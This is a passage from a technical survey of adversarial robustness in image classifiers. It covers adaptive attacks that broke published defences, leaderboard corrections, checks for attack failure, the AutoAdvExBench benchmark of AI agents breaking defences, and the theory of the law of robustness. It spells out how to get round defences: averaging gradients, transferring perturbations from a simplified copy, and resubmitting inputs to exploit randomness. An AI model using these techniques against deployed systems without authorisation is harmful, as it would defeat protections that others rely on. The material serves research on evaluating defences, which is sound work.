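An adaptive attack is designed for the defence it is run against. Almost no defence papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then selected thirteen recent defences from the leading conferences, chosen to cover different ideas, and circumvented all of them using existing techniques. Many of the papers proposing these defences had reused an adaptive attack from earlier work without changing it to suit the new defence.

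The k-Winners-Take-All defence keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the input alters which outputs are kept, so the scores change abruptly and the gradient at one point is useless a short distance away. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations around each point, which recovered the general slope. Their attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from the reported 50.0% to 0.16%.

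Detectors are designed to reject adversarial inputs instead of classifying them correctly. One of the thirteen defences added noise to each input and measured how far the scores moved, on the assumption that adversarial inputs are unusually sensitive to noise. Its designers reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Standard attacks do leave traces that such a detector can pick up. PGD produces abnormally confident errors, while attacks that seek the smallest perturbation stop close to the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the predicted class. Tramèr and colleagues avoided both traces by choosing an ordinary image from another class and perturbing the input until its scores matched that image's. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the attempts. When they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none, although it still flagged some ordinary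 images.

They also found a simpler weakness in a randomised classifier built from generative models. Its own random draws caused it to misclassify 5–10% of unperturbed test images, so an attacker could submit the same image until it failed. At 5% per attempt, 14 independent attempts give a better-than-even chance of at least one error. A system that classifies many camera frames a second would make those attempts automatically.

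### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

The Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence (2024) looked more promising. It makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, classifies them using several internal layers of the network, and combines the answers with a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any one layer. It had withstood AutoAttack, and its gradients looked meaningful because an attack that started from a blank image and aimed for "cat" produced cat-like features, as happens with truly robust networks.

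In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its designers' code and measured 61.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Plain PGD with 500 steps lowered this to 54.0%. They then computed perturbations on a copy that replaced CrossMax with a simple average and applied them to the real defence, which lowered accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging over the randomness lowered it to 27.5%, and more steps with a different loss lowered it to 11.3%. Taking the more effective of two attacks for each image gave 10.9%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, accuracy fell from 47.9% to 13.6%. They tested only 100 images, so these figures are uncertain by several points, but the drops are far larger than that.

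An existing test would have shown that the attack in the original evaluation was too weak. The tester retrains only the network's last layer so that every input is certain to have an adversarial neighbour, then runs the attack. A sound attack should find nearly all of these neighbours, but the original attack found them only 60% of the time.

Attacks can contain errors too. An earlier version of the re-evaluation overstated the damage because a bug allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the final images and using a separate program to check them against the original defence.

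### Corrections on a public leaderboard

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists each network's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. For most of its 99 entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the two figures are identical or nearly so. They differ by more than one percentage point in four cases:

| Defence | Under AutoAttack | Best known attack | Underlying network alone |
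|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the leading network | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, on another network | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Neural-ODE block | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | |

MeanSparse adds an operator to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. The neural-ODE defence adds a block that computes its output by solving a differential equation. Under AutoAttack, these two additions and k-Winners-Take-All each appeared to make an adversarially trained network more robust. Under the best known attack, each network is slightly less robust than it was without the addition. That attack was Auto-PGD with BPDA for MeanSparse, and perturbations transferred from the underlying network for the neural-ODE defence. The k-Winners-Take-All figure comes from one gradient attack and 30 restarts of Square Attack, on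 a different network from the one whose accuracy Tramèr and colleagues reduced to 0.16%.

A correction of two percentage points can decide whether a new method helps at all, even though it is small next to a fall from 50% to almost nothing. The leaderboard also has a column that flags AutoAttack results that may be unreliable. A flag means that the network needs an adaptive evaluation, but it does not provide a corrected figure. Where two figures agree, it may be only because nobody has tried an adaptive attack.

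### Testing the attack

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned the known ways in which gradient attacks go wrong into six automatic checks:

| Indicator | What triggers it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation returns an error | Use BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by at least 10% on average within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | Average over random draws |
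| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial input but returns a harmless one | Return the best point found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still contribute at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Take more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The result fools the simplified copy under attack but not the full defence | Include every part of the defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

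Pintor and colleagues found silent success in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. An evaluator can apply the first four remedies largely mechanically, but the last two require understanding the defence. Pintor and colleagues compare their checks to software testing, which finds known kinds of bug but cannot prove that none remain. The checks mostly produce yes-or-no results, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes measuring the degree of masking instead.

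These checks matter to the dispute about model size because earlier experiments that favoured larger networks had used PGD without checking that it worked. To rule out failed attacks, Gupta and colleagues compared networks of increasing size using PGD, the six indicators and AutoAttack. The larger networks were still more robust in these tests, and the indicators detected no known type of attack failure. This removes the most obvious objection to the finding, although an attack designed for those networks could still change it.

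### Automated defence-breaking

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". AutoAdvExBench tests whether AI agents can now carry out such attacks. It contains 51 implementations of published defences, taken from researchers' own code, and 24 tidier versions written as exercises for students. For each defence, the agent receives the code and 1,000 images and must return the images perturbed within the budget. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the perturbed images is less than half its accuracy on clean images.

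In the first version of the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues had the agent work in stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the published code, got 31 of the 51 defences to run properly and made 22 of them differentiable. It produced a working one-step attack on 13 and a working multi-step attack on 11. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent never correctly identified a fix. Old software was also an obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

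The conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), reports higher figures. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published implementations, and the strongest combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. Agents can therefore already break a substantial minority of defences, and newer ones very probably do better, especially at the programming that stopped earlier agents.

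The threshold is crude, however. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues nearly counts as broken because it keeps barely more than half of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack, although nobody has refuted the claim made for it. The agents' models might have seen published breaks of some of the defences in training, but giving the agents the relevant attack paper did not noticeably help them.

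Agents can also invent attacks. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents whose white-box attacks on language models outperformed more than thirty existing methods. It proposes that every new defence should at least withstand this kind of automated search. That is a sensible minimum for image classifiers too, since computing time is now cheaper than an expert's time.

### Ranking networks without attacking them

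In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) proposed judging robustness from the structure of the gradient. For each image, their method computes one gradient with respect to the pixels and keeps mainly its signs. It then marks the edges in both the image and the map of signs and measures how well they match. The idea is that a robust network responds to the outlines of objects, while a fragile one responds to scattered pixels. The images need no labels and can be unrelated to the network's task.

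With ten images per network, the scores agreed with attack-based rankings on 83.72% of pairs of networks, compared with 50% for guessing. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the locations in the gradient, agreement fell to 62.08%, so the spatial pattern carries information. The method ranked 14 image classifiers in 18.2 seconds, whereas AutoAttack took about 5.4 hours on one network. The method also works on models that answer questions about images, but less well. Average agreement was about 73% for these models, compared with 96% for classifiers tested in the ℓ2 norm.

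A score of this kind only ranks networks that share a task and a threat model, and does not measure how many inputs remain safe at a given budget. Wang and colleagues' reference rankings also come from PGD and AutoAttack, so agreement with them cannot show that the method would catch a defence that wrongly appears robust to both attacks. Ensemble Everything Everywhere gives good reason to doubt that it would, since that defence's gradients followed recognisable features and its accuracy still fell to 11%. Wang and colleagues recommend the method as a first screening to decide which networks to test with a full attack.

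## The theorem that smooth fitting needs many parameters

Gupta and colleagues found larger networks more robust even after ruling out the known kinds of attack failure. A theorem offers a possible reason: fitting the training data smoothly, meaning with a small Lipschitz constant L, can take far more parameters than just fitting it. A model should need only about n parameters to fit n training examples, because solving n equations generally takes n unknowns. But with so few parameters, the fitted function may have to change steeply between examples, which gives it a large L and small guaranteed safe radii.

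In *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) conjectured that a network with one hidden layer of k units that fits n generic examples must have a Lipschitz constant at least of order √(n/k). If each example has d input values, about n/d units are enough to fit the examples, but the conjecture implies that a smooth fit needs roughly n units. Each unit has about d weights, so the smooth fit would need about nd parameters instead of n. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, then proved a version that covers deep networks and most other models with adjustable parameters.

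### The law and its assumptions

Suppose the n training examples are independent draws from one distribution, with labels between −1 and 1. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the label once the input is known. If the correct labels are +1 and −1 and an annotator flips 1% of them at random, σ² is about 0.04. Even the best possible predictor has an average squared error of σ² on new examples, so a model with a training error clearly below σ² has fitted some of the noise. The law of robustness applies to such models. With high probability, every model in the class whose training error is at most σ² − γ satisfies

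L ≥ C · (γ/σ) · √(nd/p),

where p is the number of parameters, L is measured in the ℓ2 norm, and C covers constants and logarithmic factors. The main assumptions are:

- The labels are noisy, so σ² is above zero.
- No parameter is larger than some polynomial in n and d, and a small change in the parameters changes the model's output only slightly.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions, or come from a mixture of distributions that do.

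The bound covers every model in the class at once, so it holds however training found the model.

For CIFAR-10, n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. Without C and γ/σ, the bound works out as follows:

| Parameters p | Parameters per photograph | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 | 55 |
| 1,649,402 | 33 | 9.7 |
| 5,000,000 | 100 | 5.5 |
| 153,600,000 | 3,072 | 1 |

The network with 1,649,402 parameters is the one that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained to memorise random labels. Quadrupling the parameters halves the bound.

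Scaling the photographs so that the cube of all possible images has a diameter of 1 divides every pixel value by √3,072, or about 55. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 then allows a change with an ℓ2 length of at most 0.031. If the model outputs +1 at some input, the sign cannot change within a distance of 1/L. That distance is 0.018 when L is 55, which is too short to cover the budget, but it spans the whole cube when L is 1. An L of about 32 would cover the budget, and the bound permits that from about 150,000 parameters, or three per photograph. Under the bound, the extra factor of d is therefore needed only for much greater smoothness than the usual CIFAR-10 test requires.

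The explicit constants that Bubeck and Sellke give for one version of the theorem make the bound at least 100 times smaller for inputs spread over a sphere. At p = n, the proved bound for CIFAR-10 would then be below 1. The law describes how the smallest possible L scales with n, d and p, and is not suited to calculating L for a particular network.

### The proof

Isoperimetry means that a smooth function of a high-dimensional random input is nearly constant. For every function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0, the probability that f(x) differs from its mean by t or more is at most

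2 exp(−dt² / 2cL²),

where c is a constant that depends on the distribution. With d = 3,072, c = 1 and L = 1, an output differs from the mean by 0.1 less than once in two million draws. With L = 10 the same formula gives a number above 1, so it rules out nothing. Isoperimetry holds for suitably scaled Gaussian distributions and for uniform distributions on spheres and cubes. It also holds on some curved surfaces of lower dimension within the input space, and there the surface's own dimension takes the place of d.

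In the simplest case, the labels are random +1s and −1s and the model must fit them exactly. Suppose f is a function chosen before any data is drawn. If the mean of f is zero or above, an output of −1 is at least 1 away from the mean, and isoperimetry makes such outputs very rare. If the mean is below zero, outputs of +1 are rare instead. About half of the examples have each label, so f can fit the data only if about n/2 independent inputs all produce the rare output. Ignoring constants, the probability of this is at most exp(−nd/L²).

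Training does not fix a function in advance, however. It searches a whole class for one that fits. The chance that at least one of N functions fits is at most the sum of their separate chances (a union bound):

N · exp(−nd/L²) = exp(log N − nd/L²).

This is tiny unless log N is at least about nd/L². A model with continuous parameters can represent infinitely many functions, but Bubeck and Sellke cover the parameter space with a finite set of points close enough together that every model behaves almost like one in the set. The number of points grows exponentially with p, so log N is p up to a logarithmic factor. A fit therefore requires p to be at least about nd/L², or equivalently, L to be at least about √(nd/p).

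The full proof also handles approximate fits. If a model's training error is γ below the noise level, its outputs must be correlated with the noise in the labels. A fixed smooth function is nearly constant, so it has almost no variation that could match independent noise. The rest of the argument is unchanged.

### A construction that nearly meets the bound

Bubeck and Sellke also show that the bound cannot be much higher. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 are almost certainly all at least 1 apart, provided that n grows no faster than a polynomial in d. One can therefore place a smooth bump on each training input, as high as its label and falling to zero at a distance of 1:

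f(x) = y₁ g(‖x − x₁‖) + … + yₙ g(‖x − xₙ‖), with g(0) = 1 and g(a) = 0 for a ≥ 1.

At each training input all the other bumps are zero, so f fits every label, and its Lipschitz constant does not grow with n or d. Storing f takes n(d + 1) parameters, d for each input and one for each label. With a smaller number of parameters p, one can project the inputs onto a subspace of p/n dimensions and place the bumps there. The projection shrinks the distances between inputs, so the bumps have to be steeper by a factor of about √(nd/p), the same factor as in the law.

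This function is effectively a lookup table. A new point from the same sphere almost certainly lies at least 1 away from every training input, so f outputs 0 there. A model can have enough parameters and fit noisy labels smoothly, yet be useless on new inputs.

### Comparison with MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with an experiment on network size by Mądry and colleagues, who started with a small MNIST network that had two convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and a fully connected layer of 64 units. They repeatedly doubled these numbers and trained each network on ordinary digits, or on digits perturbed by the fast gradient sign method or by PGD, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Under PGD training, the smallest networks gave the same answer for every digit, although ordinary training could make them accurate. Larger networks reached a lower loss on the perturbed digits. Mądry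 and colleagues explain that a straight line may separate two sets of points and still cut through the boxes of permitted perturbations around them, so a robust boundary has to be more complicated.

According to Bubeck and Sellke's reading of the results, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. MNIST has 60,000 training digits of 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. But handwritten digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, and published estimates put their effective dimension slightly above 10. Bubeck and Sellke assume a value between 15 and 150, which implies that smooth fitting needs one to ten million parameters. This range is closer to the experimental results than the old rule of one parameter per example.

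They call the comparison "highly speculative" and list several mismatches. The experiment measured robust accuracy on test digits in the ℓ∞ norm, but the law concerns training error and a Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm. The noise level of MNIST is also a guess. Another reason for doubt is that a network that always gives the same answer scores about 10% on ten classes. So the jump at 200,000 parameters seems to mark the size at which PGD training stopped collapsing, which may not be the size at which a smooth fit becomes possible.

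ImageNet has 14 million images of about 200,000 values each. Bubeck and Sellke take its effective dimension to be a couple of orders of magnitude below 200,000, and so estimate that fitting it smoothly requires 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. Robustly trained ImageNet networks had 10⁸ to 10⁹ parameters in 2021, so Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust models might not exist yet simply because the networks were too small.

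That estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed dimension. One of the studies that Bubeck and Sellke cite for MNIST puts the effective dimension of ImageNet at about 40, which would reduce the requirement to 560 million parameters. Researchers were already training models of that size. Bubeck and Sellke warn that such estimates may not measure the right quantity, because data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions. Until someone can measure the relevant dimension, the law gives no usable parameter count for ImageNet.

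### How far the law reaches

The law states only a necessary condition. Enough parameters make a smooth fit possible, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find one. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues used for their main results has about three million parameters. With no change in size, its accuracy under the fast gradient sign method was 6.4% after ordinary training and 95.6% after adversarial training. As von Berg and colleagues report, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli proved in 2023 that size is sufficient for an idealised model of very wide networks, but not for a model whose first layer is frozen at random values.

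The Lipschitz constant L is also a maximum over the whole input space, so one steep spot makes it large even if no real input comes near that spot. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small, so the law would fail if it used an average instead of the maximum. A large L therefore only rules out using L to guarantee large safe radii.

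Without label noise, smooth fitting may not need many parameters. If a straight boundary separates the classes, for example, a linear model can fit the data smoothly with about d parameters, however large n is. Real datasets do contain wrong labels, and *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) cites an estimate of 3.3% in the most-cited ones. Bubeck and Sellke would also count as noise the examples that good models still get wrong, and they expect some version of the law to hold without any noise. Proving that would require analysing how training works as well as what a model can represent.

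The law applies only to models that fit the noise, so it does not apply if training stops once the error has fallen to the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke cite 2020 experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter that support early stopping, and Hou and colleagues' theorem for very wide networks also supports it.

Knowledge distillation, in which an engineer trains a large network and then trains a small one to imitate it, does not help in the same way. Imitating a smooth network does not exempt the small one from the law, which covers every function the small network can represent, wherever its parameters came from. Bubeck and Sellke also cover the case in which the large network determines which s of its P parameters the small one keeps. The bound then has s in place of p, apart from a term in the logarithm of P. That logarithm is only about 21 for a billion parameters, so the original network would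 have to be exponentially large to make a real difference.

The effect of depth is less clear. For a network with D layers, the general theorem gives a bound of √(nd/(Dp)), which seems to favour deep networks over wide ones, but Bubeck and Sellke show that the bound barely depends on D if the product of the layers' norms stays moderate. Husain and Balle (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, derive a bound that falls exponentially with the number of layers. A lower bound that falls with depth allows for smoother deep networks but does not show that any exist.

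### Without bounded weights or isoperimetry

The law needs some limit on the size of the weights. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network in which a single enormous parameter indexes a list of smooth functions. The list is so long that one of the functions almost certainly fits at least three quarters of the examples. The construction doesn't undermine the law for practical networks, because it needs an activation function so complicated that they cannot write it down.

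*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, July 2026) proves the original conjecture for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, up to one logarithmic factor, without limiting the size of the weights. (A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.) Such a network computes a function made of flat pieces that meet at creases, and creases on different planes cannot cancel each other out. If the Lipschitz constant is L, the slope can therefore change by at most 2L at any crease. This makes it possible to rewrite the network with bounded weights, however large the original ones are, so the counting argument works again. Shmalo also constructs a smooth fit with 2n hidden units for n well-separated examples in high dimensions, so the requirement of about one unit per example is close to the true minimum.

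Wu and colleagues dropped isoperimetry and allowed any distribution within a ball of radius 1. Their bound is √(n/p), smaller than Bubeck and Sellke's by a factor of √d, because a smooth function need not be nearly constant on arbitrary data. They conclude that about n parameters "may also be enough", and note that this is consistent with the sizes of networks that already fit CIFAR-10 and ImageNet robustly. Bubeck and Sellke had cited experiments on robust networks to support a requirement of nd parameters, so such experiments do not yet settle which requirement is right. A weaker lower bound does not show that fewer parameters are enough, and the stronger bound still holds for data that satisfy isoperimetry.

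Wu and colleagues also say that their result confirms the 2020 conjecture for networks with bounded weights. But the conjecture is stated in terms of the number of hidden units, k, and a network with k hidden units has about kd parameters. In terms of k, their bound is √(n/(kd)), which is weaker than the conjectured bound by a factor of √d.

Under their other bound, a model of any size that fits the data below the noise level must have L at least of order n^(1/d). This is because, as more examples fill a bounded space, some with conflicting noisy labels end up close together. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so the bound has no practical effect. With an effective dimension of 10, it would be about 3. Because the bound grows with n, Wu and colleagues suggest that reducing the training set might improve robustness. That would relax this bound, but they also prove that for some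 distributions a smooth model needs exponentially many examples to predict well.

### Average margins of classifiers

A Lipschitz constant alone is uninformative about a classifier, so von Berg and colleagues use class stability S, the average margin over the data distribution. They prove a bound on S for a finite class of classifiers on isoperimetric data, where p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers. If p is at least n and d is large, any classifier whose training error is clearly below the lowest error achievable on new data has an S of at most order √(p/(nd)). With one parameter per CIFAR-10 photograph and constants ignored, the average margin is at most about 1/55 in units where inputs have length about 1. A large average margin again requires about nd parameters.

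This partly answers the objection about worst cases, because one steep spot far from the data cannot by itself make S small. The restriction to finite classes is also milder than it looks, since a computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits. For continuous parameters, von Berg and colleagues need a different quantity, the average score gap divided by L, which again depends on the worst-case slope.

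To test the theory, Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 units to at least 99% training accuracy. They enlarged a perturbation of each input until the predicted class changed, and averaged the distances. On CIFAR-10, the average distance rose with width and then levelled off. The widest eight-layer network had about 36 million parameters, well below nd, so the limit set by the law was still rising when the average distance stopped growing, and something other than the parameter count was limiting it. They suggest that the networks were approaching the best classifier of their type, which had a test accuracy of only around 50% on CIFAR-10.

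Attacks give only an upper bound on a network's margin. This matters most for the MNIST networks built from step functions, which showed the same trend. A step function has zero gradient almost everywhere, which is a standard cause of gradient masking.

### From training examples to new inputs

The law concerns the fit to training data, while a safety engineer cares about robust accuracy on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between the two a "fantastic open problem". In February 2026, More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, took a step towards solving it. Let T be the training error and ε the attacker's ℓ2 budget. An attack changes the output by at most Lε, so the squared error on attacked training examples is at most (√T + Lε)². On new examples the average error is at least σ² even without an attack. The gap between robust test error and robust training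 error is therefore at least

σ² − (√T + Lε)².

If 1% of labels are flipped, the fit is exact and Lε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.03. A smooth fit to noisy labels therefore always makes robustness look better on the training data than it really is.

More and colleagues use this gap to recover the bound of order n^(1/d) on L. When they consider only models with a small robust error, the bound also depends on the attacker's budget. Neither result involves the number of parameters, which they note would enter only with a further assumption such as isoperimetry. How model size affects robust test error is still an open question in this setting.

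Other researchers ask how many parameters a network needs to give the right answer throughout a ball around each training example, without requiring smoothness elsewhere. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) show that the answer depends on r, the radius of the balls divided by half the smallest distance between examples of different classes. Up to logarithmic factors, a ReLU network can fit any n distinct examples in d dimensions with about √n parameters, and it needs no more than that to be correct throughout the balls when r is below 1/(5n√d). For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, that threshold is only about 0.00000007. Larger balls can require substantially more parameters. At r = 0.5, some datasets of that size require at least 768 units in the first hidden layer alone.

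*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) shows that when the classes are well separated, about nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for perfect robust accuracy on n training examples. But robust accuracy on new inputs can require a number of parameters that grows exponentially with d, even when a plane separates the classes perfectly.

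Their proof starts with a grid of K^(d−1) points on a plane, where K is the number of grid positions along each axis. They then move each point slightly to one side of the plane or the other, in any pattern, and label it by its side. The plane classifies every point correctly, so ordinary classification is easy, but an attacker can push any point back onto the plane. A robust classifier must therefore give each grid position its own label, whatever the pattern. Networks of moderate size cannot produce that many patterns, even if they are allowed to misclassify a small fraction of the points. With K = 5, there are about two million grid points in 10 dimensions and about 10⁵⁴⁷ in the 784 dimensions of MNIST.

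If the data lie on a surface with k dimensions, the required size is exponential in k instead of d, up to a logarithmic factor. The difference is large for MNIST, where k may be about 10. Li and colleagues conjecture that limits of this kind, rather than poor training methods, explain why networks lose so much robust accuracy between training and test data. Their theorem shows that some labellings are exponentially hard, but it does not establish the conjecture for photographs. Its hard cases give neighbouring grid points unrelated labels, whereas a small change to a picture of a cat usually produces another picture of a cat.

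## How robust large networks are after ordinary training

The law of robustness describes which fits are possible, but how robust a large network is depends on which of its many exact fits training finds. Ordinary training minimises the loss on unperturbed examples, which does not reward a large margin. Theorists have worked out how robust the resulting fit is for several simplified networks, and the results are mostly discouraging. In measurements on real networks, however, the larger ones are mostly more robust.

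### Two simplified wide networks

Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, analysed two simplified networks for which the result of training has an exact formula. They measure the sensitivity of a trained model f at a new input z as

S(z) = ‖z‖ · ‖∇f(z)‖,

the length of the input times the steepest slope of the output at that point. An attacker who may change the input by a fraction δ of its length can change the output by about δS. The labels are of order 1, so a sensitivity of 100 means that a change of 1% can be enough to flip the answer. A model counts as robust if S stays bounded as the number of training examples n and the number of input values d grow.

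Belkin and colleagues found double descent in the random-features model, a network whose first layer is frozen at random values. The law of robustness gives a lower bound on S of order √(nd/p), which is uninformative once the number of parameters p exceeds nd. Bombari and colleagues proved that S in the random-features model nevertheless grows at least as fast as n^(1/6), however many parameters the model has. This growth is slow, since doubling the bound takes 64 times as much data. The proof assumes noisy labels, isoperimetry and inputs of high dimension relative to n.

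A network's sensitivity depends on how the slope of the hidden units at a new input overlaps with their outputs on the training examples. If the activation function has a non-zero average slope, as the S-shaped function tanh does, this overlap grows in proportion to the number of units, which cancels the benefit of adding more. The function x² has an average slope of zero, and its overlap is far smaller. In simulations with 1,000 input values, the sensitivity of the tanh models levelled off as they grew, while the sensitivity of the x² models kept falling.

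The second model is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which replaces a network by its linear approximation in the parameters around their random starting values. A very wide network behaves almost like this approximation if its parameters barely move during training, which theorists call lazy training. The result is better than for the first model. If the activation function is even (it has the same value at x and −x), then S is at most of order √(nd/p), apart from a logarithmic factor. This matches the lower bound from the law of robustness, so for these models having enough parameters is sufficient.

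ReLU and tanh are not even functions, however, so the theorem does not cover the activation functions that most image networks use. In the NTK simulations, tanh models levelled off at about ten times the sensitivity of x² models. Bombari and colleagues restricted the theorem to even functions because this made the proof much simpler, but they conjecture that the symmetry may be essential for robustness. They also trained both kinds of model on pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, with at most 1,600 photographs. The x² models were again less sensitive, but every sensitivity plotted was above 100. By that measure, an attacker who changed a photograph by 1% could change the output of even the least sensitive model by a full unit.

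### Why training settles on fragile fits

In both of those models the hidden features stay fixed or nearly fixed, whereas practical networks learn their features. Gradient descent still tends toward some of the networks that fit the data over others, which is called its implicit bias. People usually cite this bias to explain why large networks predict well. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) and *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proved that it can also lead to fragile networks when robust ones exist.

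They studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer, two classes labelled +1 and −1, and gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) never quite reaches zero, so the parameters keep growing and only their direction settles. Earlier theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky identify that direction. Once the loss is low enough, the parameters θ approach the direction of a stationary point of the problem

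minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every training example.

A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be one. Researchers call this minimisation problem margin maximisation, but "margin" here means the size of the scores relative to the size of the parameters, not a distance between inputs. The two kinds of margin agree for a linear classifier, so a bias towards large margins should favour robustness there, but they can conflict in a network with a hidden layer.

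Frei and colleagues showed this with data that form k clusters in d dimensions. Each cluster belongs to one class, its centre lies at distance √d from the origin, and the centres are nearly perpendicular to one another. The distance between points in different clusters is therefore of order √d, and an ideal classifier would tolerate perturbations of that order.

Suppose d is 10,000 and there are 100 clusters, half in each class, with exactly perpendicular centres and all examples very close to their centres. Each centre is then 100 from the origin and about 141 from every other centre. A robust network can use one hidden unit per cluster, with a negative bias that keeps it off for all the other clusters. An attacker starting at any centre must move the input by 50 before the score falls to zero.

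A linear classifier can separate the same data by adding up the centres μ₁, …, μₖ with the signs of their labels:

w = (y₁μ₁ + … + yₖμₖ)/d.

Its score is correct at every centre, either +1 or −1, and its slope is √(k/d), or 0.1. An attacker therefore needs to move the input by only 10, by taking a step of length 1 along each of the 100 cluster directions. Each step changes the score by only 0.01, but together they change it by 1. On the robust network, 99 of those steps have no effect because the corresponding units stay off.

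Frei and colleagues proved that gradient flow leads to ReLU networks with the same weakness as the linear classifier. Although these networks are not linear, they remain sensitive along all k cluster directions at once. A perturbation of order √(d/k) flips the classification of almost every new example, provided that each class has a fixed share of the clusters.

The parameter norm helps to explain why. In the example with 100 clusters, the robust network needs 100 units with sizeable biases to keep them switched off. When its parameters are scaled to be as small as possible while still giving scores of 1, their squares add up to about 200. Two ReLU units can reproduce the linear classifier with squared parameters that add up to only 0.4, so a procedure that favours small parameters will tend towards this fragile solution. This comparison is only an illustration, since gradient flow need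 not reach the minimum. The proof instead uses the conditions that hold at every stationary point, where the weights of each hidden unit are a weighted sum of training inputs.

The same networks predict well on new data. Frei and colleagues need only about k training examples, up to logarithmic factors, to guarantee a low test error at any width. The implicit bias thus leads to good clean accuracy but poor robustness. The same data also allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust. If the clusters are tight, a nearest-neighbour classifier predicts well, and an attacker needs a perturbation of order √d to fool it.

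In the theorem, a single perturbation works on almost every input, apart from its sign, and on every network that training could produce. This would explain why attackers can find universal perturbations, which fool a real network on many images at once, and why perturbations transfer between separately trained networks.

Vardi and colleagues proved an earlier version that requires the training examples to be nearly perpendicular. The training set must therefore contain fewer examples than each input has values, and the guarantee covers only attacks on those examples. In their experiments, however, the same perturbation flipped the network's label for almost every example in much larger training sets, and widening the network did not change the size of perturbation needed.

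It is unclear how much of this applies to photographs, which do not fall into perpendicular clusters. The theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer, trained indefinitely without weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). It predicts fragility only when there are many clusters, since √(d/k) is otherwise not much smaller than √d. It gives only the order of magnitude of the perturbation, so a wider network could still be more robust by a constant factor.

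### When to stop training

Since endless training can end at a fragile network, stopping earlier might help. Hou and colleagues proved that it does for very wide networks in the lazy regime that learn to predict a number from noisy labels. Their adversarial risk is the squared error at the worst point within an ℓ2 distance r of the input, averaged over inputs. If s describes the smoothness of the true function (roughly, how many derivatives it has), no method can achieve a better rate than

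r^(2 min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

The first term is the error due to the attack, since the true function also changes within a distance r. The second is the usual error from learning from n noisy examples. For true functions that are smooth enough (s above d/2), a wide network achieves this rate if training stops at a time of order n^((d+1)/(2s+d)).

If training continues to an exact fit, the risk is at least of order log(nr^d), where nr^d is roughly the number of training examples within the attacker's reach. The risk therefore grows without limit as that number does. Because the network fits every noisy label exactly, the attacker can move the input to the nearby example with the largest label error. Among 1,000 normally distributed errors, the largest is typically more than three standard deviations. Hou and colleagues saw this effect when they trained a network with 100,000 hidden units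 on ten points. The early-stopped function was smooth, while the final one had a sharp spike at each noisy point.

They also examined an interpolating method whose overfitting is benign, meaning that its average error approaches zero as the amount of data grows. Its adversarial risk still diverges, so benign overfitting offers no protection against an attacker in this setting.

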